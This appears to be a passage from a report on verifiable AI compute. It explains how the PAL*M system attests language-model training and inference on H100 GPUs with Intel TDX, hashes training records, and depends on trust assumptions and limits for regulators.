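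### PAL\*M: training and inference on an H100

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests much larger jobs on an H100 and an Intel processor with TDX. It produces evidence for training, fine-tuning, testing and running language models. It measures a job's inputs and outputs inside a confidential virtual machine and adds the GPU's own attestation report, and the processor authenticates the result. Overhead was below 11% for common operations.

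Training data is a particular problem because it often doesn't fit in memory. The Pile, a well-known text dataset, takes up more than 800 GB. Training programs leave such a dataset on disk and read records from it in random order, and whoever controls the server could change a record at any time. If the dataset fits in protected memory, PAL\*M loads and hashes it once. Otherwise, it hashes each record when the program reads it and combines the hashes with an *incremental multiset hash*, which gives the same value whatever the order of the records. The evidence therefore covers the records the program used.

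This answers the question about data better than a measurement of memory could, but it relies on strong assumptions. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust the H100's hardware and exclude physical attacks and side channels. They checked the attestation protocol with an automated tool, but that check doesn't establish that the virtual machine's software measures everything correctly. The evidence also covers only the job that produced it. A company could present valid evidence for one training run and omit another, so the regulator would still need a way to account for the rest of the accelerator's time.

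PAL\*M also shows that modern servers already use shared-key attestation internally. When the virtual machine requests evidence, the Intel processor computes a MAC over the measurements. An enclave on the same machine checks the MAC and signs the measurements for outsiders. The MAC is fast, and the machine does not have to share its key with a distant verifier. But outsiders see only the signature, so an attacker who could forge it would not need to break the MAC.
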